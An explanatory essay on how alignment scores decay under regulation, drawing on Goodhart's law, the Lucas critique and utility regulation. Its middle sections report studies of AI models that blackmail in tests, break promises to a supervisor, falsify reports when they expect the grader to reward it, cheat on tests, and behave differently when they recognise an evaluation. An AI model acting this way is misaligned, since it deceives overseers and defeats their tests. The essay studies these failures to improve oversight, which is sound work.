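Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that as more decisions depend on a social indicator, people come under more pressure to corrupt it and are more likely to distort the activity it monitors. In a school experiment in Texarkana, for example, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught them the answers to items on the final test. This made the scores meaningless and the teaching worse. Campbell's law attributes the breakdown to corruption, whereas Goodhart's law doesn't specify a cause and Lucas's explanation requires only ordinary decisions.

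Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a measure can fail when someone optimises for it. In the regressional case, choosing the highest scorers also selects for good luck, so their true quality falls short of their scores. In the extremal case, scores move beyond the range in which the measure tracked the goal. In the causal case, a regulator's intervention changes the link between measure and goal. In the adversarial case, people with other aims exploit the measure. The regressional and extremal cases can mislead even a regulator that only chooses among existing models. The Lucas critique concerns responses to a rule, so it fits best with the causal and adversarial cases.

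### A regression before and after regulation

Suppose safety has an average of zero and a variance of 1 across models. Before regulation, a model's score equals its safety plus a random error with a variance of 0.25. The slope of the best straight-line prediction of safety from the score is their covariance divided by the variance of the score, or 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. A model that scores one point higher is therefore 0.8 points safer on average, and random error accounts for the other 0.2.

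Suppose a law now attaches consequences to the score, and developers respond with work that improves only their test results. This test-specific effort adds 2 points on average, with a variance of 1 across developers, and is unrelated to how safe their models are. The average score rises from 0 to 2, so the old relation predicts a gain of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 units of safety, although safety has not changed. The slope falls from 0.8 to 1/(1 + 0.25 + 1) = 0.44.

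| Score | Predicted safety from the old relation | Best prediction after the law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.89 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.89 |

If every developer had added exactly 2 points, the slope would still be 0.8, and the regulator could restore the old standard by raising the pass mark by 2. Variation in how many points developers add does more lasting damage, because the regulator can't tell whether a high scorer is safe or just well prepared for the test.

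A pass mark could make this worse, since developers of less safe models have the most to gain from test-specific effort. Suppose each developer added just enough of this effort to make up for its model's lack of safety. The effort would still average 2 points with a variance of 1, but the slope would be zero. Every model would score about 2, with the remaining differences due to luck.

Businesses in Lucas's Phillips curve example make the same calculation. When a business sees an unexpected price rise, it attributes a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the rise to its own product, where τ² is the variance of product-specific price movements and σ² is the variance of unexpected general inflation. When general inflation is more erratic, that share falls and businesses respond less to any given price rise. A regulator should likewise give less weight to each point on the score when developers differ more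 in how they prepare for the test.

### When successful regulation hides a real link

A weaker correlation does not by itself prove gaming. McLeay and Tenreyro (2019), in *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve*, show that good policy can also hide a causal link. Leaving out expected future inflation, their Phillips curve is:

π = κ·x + u

Here π is inflation relative to its target, x is output relative to the economy's potential, and u is a shock to costs. The central bank tries to minimize π² + λ·x², where λ is the weight it puts on output. It does best by setting π = −(λ/κ)·x.

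If κ = 0.5 and λ = 0.25, the bank responds to a shock that would raise inflation by 1 point by holding output 1 point below potential, and inflation rises by only half a point. Over many such shocks, inflation in the data falls by half a point for each extra point of output, although extra output actually raises inflation by half a point. McLeay and Tenreyro mention a thermostat analogy credited to Milton Friedman. In a house with a good thermostat, the heating runs more on cold days while the temperature hardly changes, so heating and temperature look unrelated.

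The same thing can happen with an alignment score. Suppose the numbers are those from before the law, with no gaming, and officials use the score to decide how many extra safeguards each model needs. For each point a model loses, they require safeguards worth 0.8 units of safety. The covariance between the score and the safety of the released model is then 1 − 0.8 × 1.25 = 0. The score no longer predicts which released models are safe, but the variance of their safety has fallen from 1 to 0.2. If officials dropped the test because it seemed useless, the variance would return to 1.

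McLeay and Tenreyro recover the hidden relation by looking where policy cannot offset it. A central bank sets one interest rate for the whole country, so it can't offset differences between cities. In data from US metropolitan areas, they find a short-run slope at least twice as large as any of their estimates from national data. An AI regulator could compare scores with models' behaviour from before it required extra safeguards, or from countries where no official acted on the score. If the score still predicts safety in those cases, the rule may be working well, and if it doesn't, gaming becomes a more likely explanation.

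### What would survive a change of rule

A score is more likely to keep predicting safety if its link to safety doesn't depend on why developers acted. Encrypting a model's weights makes a stolen copy harder to use, whether the company did it out of caution or to satisfy an inspector. But a model can score better on a set of known questions either because it has become safer or because it has learned the questions. It is therefore safer to reward measures tied to a mechanism that directly reduces risk, though this can still lead developers to put less effort into other safeguards.

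*Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (Vansteenberghe, 2026) explains that data from one policy regime cannot establish that a relation will survive a change in policy. It is encouraging if the relation has held through past changes, but that doesn't guarantee it will hold through the next one.

A regulator can also model how developers will respond. Machine-learning researchers study this as performative prediction, in which acting on a prediction changes the data it is meant to describe. In the regression example, suppose that developers' reward for each point is proportional to the slope the regulator uses, and that their test-specific effort is proportional to that reward. With a slope of 0.8, effort has a variance of 1 and the true slope is 0.44. If the regulator switches to 0.44, developers gain less from each point and put in less test-specific effort,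 so the scores become more informative and the true slope rises to 0.64. Switching to 0.64 increases that effort again, and the true slope falls to 0.53.

If the regulator keeps updating in this way, and corrects for the average inflation of scores each time, the slope settles at about 0.57. At that slope, its predictions fit the behaviour they cause. But a regulator that anticipated how developers would respond would choose about 0.50, because developers game the scores less when the slope is lower. This would reduce the average squared error of its predictions only slightly, from 0.43 to 0.41, but developers would also waste less effort on the test.

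Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, analyse a related problem in which people manipulate the inputs to a prediction at a known cost. They evaluate each candidate formula by the manipulation it would provoke. If the cost depends on the absolute size of the manipulation, correcting for it lowers the formula's intercept, which resembles raising a pass mark for everyone. If the cost depends on percentage changes, the correction lowers the slopes. A regulator using this method would have to estimate what manipulation costs AI developers, who have a reason to say that gaming is difficult.

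Past rule changes could supply some of the missing evidence. Lucas thought analysts could hope to forecast responses to a new policy if governments acted through rules that people understood and the data covered earlier rule changes. Each time a government changed the stakes of an alignment test, researchers would learn a little more about how developers respond.

They would need to watch for more than a year. Castañeda and Guerrero (2019), in *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation*, argue that policies change behaviour through preferences and social learning as well as expectations. In their model, officials gradually learn how much corruption goes unpunished and adjust their conduct. Test-specific work could spread similarly between developers, as each company sees what its rivals get away with.

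### How much the critique matters in practice

Economists disagree about the size of the problem. As Vansteenberghe recounts, Rudebusch found in 2005 that the Lucas critique had only modest empirical importance for models of monetary policy. Rudebusch also thought weak statistical tests were unlikely to explain the failure to detect changes in behaviour. Lindé, however, had found in 2001 that a standard test could not detect the critique's relevance in small samples. In 2003, Estrella and Fuhrer found that some models built around people's expectations, which should cope better with a change of policy, were less stable than older models that left expectations out.

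Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, argue that Lucas overstated how hard it is to estimate the effects of policy when policy itself responds to the economy. In their view, this and related overstatements discouraged useful research on stabilization policy for about two decades. They point to engineering methods for finding policies that work reasonably well across a range of possible parameter values. An AI regulator could likewise choose a rule that performs tolerably whether gaming turns out to be common or rare.

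Vansteenberghe treats how much the critique matters as an empirical question, and interprets McLeay and Tenreyro's work as a case where it applied. The slope that economists could estimate from national data changed because the central bank's rule had changed. One test can therefore show little evidence of the critique while another shows clear signs of it.

Lindé's concern about small samples applies especially to AI because there are few leading developers. In the regression example, suppose researchers could observe true safety perfectly for 10 models before the law and 10 after it. They would have only about a 40% chance of detecting the fall in slope from 0.8 to 0.44 at the usual 5% significance level. For an 80% chance, they would need about 25 models in each period, and more if they observed safety with error. With so few models, failing to detect a change would be only weak evidence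 that the score still predicted safety as well as before.

The modest effects Rudebusch found also offer little reassurance about AI. Monetary policy affects millions of households and businesses, many of which pay little attention to the central bank's rule. A score-based law would affect a few expert companies with large sums at stake, and they would probably study the rule closely. How AI developers have responded to tests is a separate question, but it would be unwise to assume they will respond as little as the public does to monetary policy.

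### Designing rules for measures that decay

One precaution is to keep some measures free of consequences. Andersen could detect the effect of targeting because central banks had not targeted other measures of money. Similarly, a regulator could run a second set of tests on the same behaviour and attach no consequences to the results. In the regression example, the average official score would rise by 2 points while the second average stayed the same, and the regulator could infer from the gap that companies had put effort into the official test specifically. If both rose by 2 points, the improvement would more likely be real, unless the tests were so similar that preparing for one also helped with the other.

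The second set of tests must have no consequences for developers, in practice as well as in law. If officials investigated every company with a large gap between its two scores, developers would soon prepare for both sets. The regulator can reduce this risk by using the results to judge the official test instead of the companies, and by publishing only averages.

A regulator could get clearer evidence of how legal consequences affect scores by introducing them at random. There are too few large developers to divide into useful groups, but the regulator could divide the tests, for example by randomly choosing 10 of 20 to count in the first year. If scores rose faster on those 10, the difference would measure the effect of the consequences, and outside evidence of safety could show how much of the rise reflected improved safety.

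Such trials may mislead because people respond differently to temporary and permanent policies, as in Lucas's tax credit example. Developers who expect the other 10 tests to count next year may prepare for them early, which would make the effect look too small. If developers instead expect the whole scheme to end, they may not adapt, and their behaviour would be weak evidence of how they would respond to a permanent law.

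Campbell (1969) observed in *Reforms as experiments* that most administrators prefer to limit evaluations to those whose outcomes they can control. An agency that has spent years building a test has a similar reason to avoid finding out that the test no longer predicts safety, so a separate body should check it.

That body would need evidence of safety from outside the tests. The essay on AI's measurement trap in Issues in Science and Technology recommends a standing review of whether metrics still track the intended risks. It cites a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring after release was much less developed than testing before it. Companies' own incident reports would be poor evidence if reporting an incident brought a penalty, because Campbell's law would apply to those reports too. Reports from customers, insurers and outside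 researchers would be harder for a developer to control.

The essay lists several warning signs, including scores that suddenly reach the maximum, shrinking differences between the best systems, and rising scores without better real-world results. Shrinking differences are an unreliable sign, because real progress can also bring scores closer together and test-specific effort can spread them apart. In the regression example, the variance of scores falls from 1.25 to 0.25 if developers of less safe models make up their shortfall with test-specific effort, but rises to 2.25 if that effort is unrelated to safety. Comparing scores with real-world results is more informative, as long as reviewers account for safeguards that officials required because of a low score.

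The essay also proposes that every major evaluation framework carry a sunset clause, so that a benchmark lapses unless someone shows that it still works. An expiry date makes gaming less profitable. Suppose a developer could spend $30 million on training data that helps only with the official test, and the higher score would be worth $10 million a year. The developer would profit if the test lasted five years but lose money if it lasted two. Safety work that would also help with the next test keeps more of its value when the current one expires.

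If tests are replaced often, regulators lose the ability to compare models over time, and developers can lobby for an easier test at each renewal. Legislators also have to decide what happens if a test expires before its replacement is ready. Stopping approvals would penalize safe and unsafe developers alike, but if the old test stayed in force, the expiry date would have little effect. Officials could instead decide case by case until the new test is ready. Publishing the expiry date and renewal conditions in advance would keep the system predictable, which Lucas considered necessary for forecasting how people will respond.

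## What is known about AI developers and their scores

No AI developer has yet faced a law based on an alignment score, so nobody has seen how developers respond to one. But there is evidence of what happens when they try to improve a score for other reasons, such as to fix a fault that a test exposed or to climb a public leaderboard.

### Training on cases like the test

The Anthropic experiments by Kutasov and colleagues come closest to measuring distortion directly. Training a model on dilemmas like those in a test improved its results on that test but not on separate automated audits. Training on conversations in which the model gives advice improved both.

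Comparing copies of one model in this way shows how much each kind of training raises the test score and how much it improves behavior outside the test. However, Anthropic built the audits itself, and they cover a limited set of failures. A rule that rewarded only the test score would reward both kinds of training equally.

The researchers consider training on material similar to the test risky as well as wasteful, because it makes misalignment harder to detect. The model's original failures on the test were a warning of a wider problem. The training removed almost all of those failures, but the wider problem remained.

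Anthropic used the test-like cases to train two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate in the test fell to nearly zero. The later Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with newer methods, also scored about zero. A regulator relying on the blackmail test could not have told Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 apart, but Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often in situations far from the test. This comparison is less controlled than the experiments because the models differ in other ways.

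The same study is good evidence that some alignment work is complementary. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs.

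Training that carries over to situations outside the test has to be done carefully, and a hurried version would have done little even for the test score. To produce the advice conversations, the researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely. When they skipped that step, the model misbehaved in 19% of test cases, compared with about 1% when they included it and 22% before the training.

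Raising scores may also become easier. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents that worked on ten alignment failures, and the company has released the software for other developers to use. Anthropic cautions that its evaluations are only proxies for real misalignment and that it did not test whether the agents' gains survive extensive further training.

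### Models that learn what the grader rewards

A model can learn to pursue a score without anyone at the company intending it. During reinforcement learning, an automated process called a grader scores the model's outputs, and those scores determine its reward. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it expects the grader to score highly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

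To separate them, the researchers gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then did a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the work only by using it.

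This experiment used an early and a late snapshot of OpenAI's o3 model, both from a capability training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each snapshot broke its promise.

| Snapshot | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but far less honest when it believed otherwise. It could therefore rank higher on an official test that plainly rewarded honesty, even though its honesty depended much more on what it expected the grader to reward.

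A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the grader's influence rose during training, while the relative influence of users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed little. The rise was clear on two of the four main coding evaluations, but results on the other two were mixed.

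Models that had learned to cheat on tests shifted even further towards the grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues found an average shift of 33 percentage points in the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and 86 in a version that others had trained to cheat. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

OpenAI did not release these o3 snapshots, and safety training might have changed the result. The invented documents may also have had unintended effects on the models. The experiment does not estimate how common reward-seeking is in products. It does show that a developer acting in good faith can see its honesty score improve and still have a model whose honesty depends on the grader.

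### Models that recognise tests

Test results are also less informative if a model can tell that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the company's newest model in the study scored higher than its older ones.

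That measures ability, and the evidence on whether models act on it is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to say that it was being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites other work in which the effects differed in size and direction between models. In one study of open-weight models, adding or removing such remarks had at most a small effect on the models' answers.

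Reading a model's outputs is not enough to tell whether it has noticed a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open-weight models and found that each model's internal activity differed between tests and ordinary conversations. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs gave no sign that it had noticed a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which outputs would give one. They also mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model remarked on being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

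When a model behaves better because it recognises a test, a regulator cannot remove the error by asking more questions, which would only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests. Outside testers face this problem too. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, describes a British government institute's tests of whether four leading models would sabotage safety research. The institute found no confirmed sabotage. Its result is more credible than a developer's own because it had no product to sell, but a model that recognised the test could still have behaved differently in real use.

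### What developers choose to report

The best-documented case of developers working to raise a public score concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The votes show what users like, which is only an indirect measure of alignment. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the site let a few providers test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

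Choosing the best of 27 versions raises a score even if all are equally good. In the earlier pass-mark example, five attempts raised a developer's chance of passing from 16% to 58%, and 27 would raise it to 99%. Actual versions also differ in quality, so some of the gain from choosing among them is a real improvement.

Private testing and frequent comparisons also gave some companies more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data on the site, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. They also trained models on mixtures with different shares of this data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. They interpret this as tuning to the leaderboard, though training on real users' questions may also make a model more useful. They disclose that several of them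 worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit", with different models used for different benchmarks. It also says that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, to be created, and that the partners kept this secret until OpenAI announced results for o3. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. Outsiders could not check whether it kept to the agreement, though none of this shows that it broke it.

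According to *GardenBench* (2026), developers often publish their own evaluations selectively, and outside researchers have sometimes measured lower scores than the developers reported. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) lists which of 56 benchmarks appeared in 11 commercial model releases from April 2025 to March 2026. Only three releases reported a result for social bias. All three used BBQ, and two reported no other bias test.

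However, a missing score is weak evidence that a company is hiding something. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) points out that leading developers have stopped reporting some older tests because nearly every strong model now does well on them. Cost or marketing may explain other omissions. Without a list of every test a company ran, a reader can't tell which explanation applies.

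### What safety benchmarks measure

In 2024, Ren and colleagues reported that many safety benchmarks largely track general capability. A developer could therefore report progress on safety just by building a more capable model. A regulator that rewarded higher scores on these benchmarks would then be rewarding work that the market already rewards.

Later work found that capability can distort safety scores in other ways. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) tested 26 small open models on five sets of tests. For most of the tests, another AI system gave each answer 1 if it was safe, 0 if it was harmful and 0.5 if it was unclear. Weak models gave many unclear answers, often because they couldn't handle the question. Under this scoring, a model that answers everything with gibberish would average 0.5, the same as one that refuses half of all dangerous requests and helps with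 the rest. Counting unclear answers as safe would raise the first model's score to 1, and counting them as harmful would lower it to 0, while the second model's score would stay at 0.5. The study found that reasonable choices of this kind changed the rankings substantially. The problem is probably less severe among leading systems, because the tests were designed for larger models than those in the study.

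Refusal rates are especially easy to game, because a developer required to meet a minimum rate could make its model refuse indiscriminately. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on risky and benign biological research requests and scored how well each model distinguished between them. One common way to calculate such a score is to subtract the share of benign requests refused from the share of risky requests refused, so a model that refuses 90% of each type gets zero. Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any other model in the study, but its score was near zero. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 but distinguished between the requests better.

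Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026). They classed 170 (81%) as testing only known risks with predetermined triggers, and two as testing for unforeseen failures. About 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of answers that passed. Only 36 distinguished between degrees of harm, and 14 of those included a principled reason for their scale. About a third specified which risks they left out.

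Pass rates also don't account for how often a situation arises. Yu and colleagues estimate exposure by multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests in a self-harm category and 95.1% in a category for hateful or toxic content. But the second kind was nearly three times as common, so the estimated exposure per million conversations was about 11 for self-harm and 69 for hateful or toxic content. A developer rewarded for its average refusal rate would have no reason to consider how common each kind of request is.

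Developers may still work on the risks that the review says tests omit, and there is some evidence that they do so by other means. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks in universities and companies. The interviewees often did not know whether anyone used their benchmarks. Those in industry said their own companies relied instead on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback to make safety decisions. One interviewee complained that a good or bad score had no clear consequence, except to let a company say its product was fine.

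The sample was five people recruited through the researchers' own networks and social media, so it can't represent the whole field. If their experience is common, though, developers have had little reason to game many published safety benchmarks. Current scores on those benchmarks could then be fairly free of gaming but still be a poor guide to scores under a law, consistent with the Lucas critique.

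### Measuring the effect of a law

Almost all this evidence comes from settings where scores had no legal consequences. It shows that distortion is possible and often easy, but not how large it would be if a regulator acted on the scores. The effect could be larger than on a leaderboard, because permission to sell a model is worth more than a high ranking, or smaller, because a law can punish false reports and give auditors access to records. Researchers are more likely to investigate and publish striking failures than tests that worked as intended, so the known cases probably overstate how often scores are misleading.

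A regulator could estimate the size of this effect by tracking how much of each improvement on the official test carries over to the second set of tests described earlier, which has no consequences for developers. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) recommends publishing such held-out tests alongside targeted benchmarks. Suppose that before a law takes effect, developers who gain 10 points on the official test typically gain 8 on the held-out tests. If the same 10-point gain comes with only 3 points on the held-out tests afterwards, the share that carries over has fallen from 80% to 30%. The regulator would have to check that the held-out scores were not already close to their maximum, because that would produce the same fall without any gaming.

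Training records would help to explain a fall in scores. Kutasov's team was able to identify which released models had trained on cases similar to the test, and a regulator could require every developer to disclose this information about its own models. If developers also saved copies of each model at several stages of training, an auditor could check whether the official score rose sharply after a particular batch of data while other results stayed the same.

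To detect selective reporting, the regulator needs a count of every version and test, including abandoned ones. Singh's team proposed that Chatbot Arena publish all results permanently and limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found large differences in how much developers disclose about chemical and biological tests. It proposes that developers announce in advance what evidence would indicate a substantial increase in risk, which would make it harder for them to change their standard after seeing the results.

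Auditors allowed to retrain a copy of the model could repeat the experiment on promises. A regulator could then track the gap between the two copies from one release to the next. The gap was 16 points for the early o3 snapshot and 78 for the late one. It should not become a target, because some models recognised related experiments as tests and chose the answer they thought the evaluators wanted.

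None of these figures would show whether a company had taken staff off security or long-term research to raise its score. Auditors would need staffing and budget records for that, and a regulator could start collecting them now, before any such law takes effect.

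## Price caps, cost-based regulation and unmeasured quality

Utility regulators have collected companies' cost records for decades. They have tried both strong and weak incentives on electricity, telephone and water companies whose quality they could measure only in part. In the multitask model, cutting costs is the measured task and quality is the task that may suffer.

### Two ways to limit a monopoly's prices

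A company that owns the only wires or pipes in an area can overcharge its customers, so a regulator limits its prices. Under cost-of-service regulation, the company may charge enough to cover its costs and earn a permitted return on its capital. If its costs fall, its revenue falls too. Under a price cap, the regulator fixes a maximum price for several years, and the company keeps whatever it saves.

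Tirole (2014), in *Market Failures and Public Policy*, describes both schemes by the power of the incentive, which is the share of each extra dollar of cost that the company bears. The power is zero if the regulator reimburses all costs and one if the price is fixed. Real schemes fall in between, because regulators review cost-based prices only from time to time and use past costs when they reset price caps.

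Suppose an electricity company can save $4 million by buying supplies more cheaply, which takes $1 million worth of managers' effort. It can also save $3 million by trimming fewer trees near its lines, but the resulting power cuts would cost customers $8 million and the company $1 million in complaints and lost sales.

| Rule | Company's gain from better buying | Company's gain from less trimming | What it does | Gain to everyone |
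|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reimbursement | −$1m | −$1m | Neither | $0 |
| Company keeps 30% of savings | $0.2m | −$0.1m | Better buying | $3m |
| Price cap | $3m | $2m | Both | −$3m |
| Price cap with an $8m penalty for the power cuts | $3m | −$6m | Better buying | $3m |

The price cap rewards both savings because the company's accounts don't show which came from efficiency and which from neglect. A weaker incentive or a penalty for poor quality solves the problem in this example, but the penalty must exceed the $2 million the company gains by trimming trees less. Branches can take years to reach the lines. If only a fifth of the harm appears before the penalty scheme ends, the penalty falls to $1.6 million and trimming less becomes profitable again.

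Cost-of-service regulation also distorts incentives. The blog post *Regulation and Utility Performance* points out that US utilities earn a profit on capital investments but not on operating work such as tree trimming. A utility may therefore prefer new equipment to maintenance, even when maintenance would prevent more power cuts.

### Laffont and Tirole on quality

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole worked out how strong a regulated company's incentives should be. In their basic model, the company's cost is C = β − e, where β is its underlying cost and e is the effort its managers put into reducing it. The company knows β and e, but the regulator observes only C. If the company bears a share p of its costs, the managers add effort until the burden of one more unit equals p, the share of the resulting saving that the company keeps. Only a fixed price, under which p equals one, produces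 the efficient level of effort.

A fixed price also rewards luck. If the regulator doesn't know whether a company's underlying cost is $60 million or $100 million, and the public needs the service in either case, it has to offer $100 million. A low-cost company then keeps $40 million it did nothing to earn. Laffont and Tirole propose a menu of contracts from which efficient companies choose a fixed price and others choose to share their costs with the regulator.

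*Provision of quality and power of incentive schemes in regulated industries* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) adds quality to this choice. In a simplified version, suppose one more unit of quality costs $10 million and earns the company $4 million in later sales. A company that bears a share p of its costs would pay 10p million dollars for that unit, so it will provide it only if p is below 0.4. Raising p makes managers work harder to cut costs, but it also makes quality more expensive for the company.

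The best response depends on when buyers learn about quality. Buyers discover the quality of an experience good only after buying it. Current sales then contain no information about quality, and the regulator can influence both quality and cost only through the cost rule. The more the regulator cares about quality, the weaker the cost incentive should be. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), a background paper for Tirole's Nobel prize, explains that this result applies to managers who care mainly about current profits. A company that cares more about future sales has its own reason to protect quality, so the regulator can give it stronger cost incentives.

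Buyers can judge a search good's quality before they pay, so higher quality increases sales. The regulator can therefore reward sales to encourage quality and use the cost rule to encourage efficiency. A concern for quality may then justify stronger cost incentives, because each reduction in unit cost is worth more if the regulator wants the company to sell more.

Some buyers never learn the quality of what they bought. For example, a customer can't tell how well a dam would have withstood a flood that never came. The prospect of later sales then gives the company almost no reason to provide quality, and having to pay even a small share of the cost may deter it. If the company is fully reimbursed, it is like the remodeller on a fixed wage, with no financial reason either to refuse a request for careful work or to do such work unasked.

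*Three Factors Limiting the Power of Incentives*, an unsigned article on telecommunications regulation, reports that the US Department of Defense has often used this reasoning to justify reimbursing contractors' costs where it can't specify quality exactly in advance. An alternative to weakening cost incentives is to monitor quality more closely, which Tirole concludes should accompany strong incentives. He adds that strong incentives also raise profits, which gives firms more reason to capture the regulator.

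### Evidence from electricity

Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka (2010) tested this advice on US electricity distributors between 1993 and 1999, when some moved from cost-of-service regulation to price caps or similar plans. Only some of the new plans included quality standards with rewards or penalties. According to *Regulatory impact on Quality of Electricity Distribution Services* (Weiss, Ravillard and colleagues, 2023), the study found that quality deteriorated under strong cost incentives without such standards and improved when the plans included them. *Incentives to Quality and Investment* (Cambini, Fumagalli and Rondi, 2016) reports that the study also found that maintenance spending shortened outages.

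This is close to the table's comparison of a price cap with and without a quality penalty. But regulators did not assign the plans at random. They may, for example, have been more likely to add standards where service was already poor. Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka used instrumental variables, a statistical method for separating a policy's effect from the reasons for adopting it, but the method relies on assumptions that are hard to verify.

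Later estimates of the effect of quality standards vary widely. Weiss and colleagues studied 143 distributors in nine Latin American and Caribbean countries from 2003 to 2019. After regulators introduced financial incentives for quality, the average customer's minutes without power fell by 40% and interruptions by 45%. These before-and-after differences may include other improvements, but a separate statistical analysis also found that the incentives had a significant effect.

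Malla's *The Effects of Quality Standards on Electricity Service Reliability*, a paper from Illinois State University, shows that simple comparisons can mislead. Among 62 US utilities between 1998 and 2011, customers of utilities with quality standards lost power for an average of 108 minutes a year, 25% less than the 144 minutes for customers of utilities without them. After accounting for features such as customer density and underground lines, Malla attributes a reduction of just under 4% to the standards, and finds no significant effect on the number of outages.

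An Italian scheme shows how electricity distributors respond to financial incentives. The regulator set each district a target for the average minutes of interruption per customer. For each minute below the target, the distributor earned 18 euro cents per kilowatt of average household demand and 36 cents per kilowatt of other demand, and it lost the same amount for each minute above. In a district with 10,000 kilowatts of each type of demand, one minute was worth €5,400.

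Cambini and colleagues examined 115 zones of Italy's largest distributor from 2004 to 2009. Past incentive payments helped predict later capital spending but not operating spending, which includes maintenance. Penalties influenced investment most where service was very poor, and rewards influenced it only where service was already excellent. In zones with average quality, neither seemed to affect investment. A regulator that assumes companies respond equally to every euro could therefore pay large rewards for little new investment.

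The evidence supports attaching consequences to quality that a regulator can count, but these studies measure the outages that quality schemes are meant to reduce, so they can't show whether work outside the schemes suffered. Until 2008, the Italian payments depended only on the duration of interruptions longer than three minutes. The regulator then added a second indicator, the number of interruptions, including short ones.

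### Mixed results in telecommunications

Uneven effects are easier to see in telephone service because it has many dimensions. *The effects of incentive regulation in the telecommunications industry* (Kridel, Sappington and Weisman, 1996), an early survey, found that stronger incentives had raised productivity and investment without apparent harm to quality. *The Effects of Incentive Regulation on Retail Telephone Service Quality* (Sappington, 2003), a later review of the US studies, found that some aspects of service were better under incentive regulation than under cost-of-service regulation and others were worse.

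Ai, Martinez and Sappington (2004), in *Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality*, found that between 1991 and 2002, telephone companies under price caps and plans that shared earnings with customers installed new lines faster, received fewer reports of faults and had more satisfied customers. But they kept fewer installation appointments and took longer to fix reported faults. Modern equipment may have reduced faults while smaller repair crews took longer to reach them. An average of all the indicators could have hidden both changes.

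*Three Factors Limiting the Power of Incentives* reports that British Telecom's quality began to decline soon after the company was privatised and put under a price cap in 1984. Quality standards and ways to verify them followed. Sappington's *Regulating Service Quality* (2005) surveys such remedies across the utility industries. According to Cambini and colleagues' summary of that survey, strong incentives to cut costs need to be paired with minimum standards, or with rewards and penalties, to secure good service.

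### Misreporting and supervision in English water

England privatised its water companies in 1989 and capped their prices. The regulator, Ofwat, later added financial rewards and penalties for performance, and much of the information on performance came from the companies themselves. In 2019 Ofwat found that Southern Water had deliberately misreported the performance of its sewage works between 2010 and 2017. Staff who knew when samples were due had arranged for no treated wastewater to flow at those times, so there was nothing to test.

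Southern Water agreed to a package worth £126 million, most of it in rebates to customers. About £91 million of the package was for penalties the company would have paid if it had reported honestly. In 2021 a court also fined it £90 million for thousands of illegal sewage discharges. The quality penalty had given the company a reason to falsify the measure as well as to improve its sewage works, and the regulator took years to discover the falsification.

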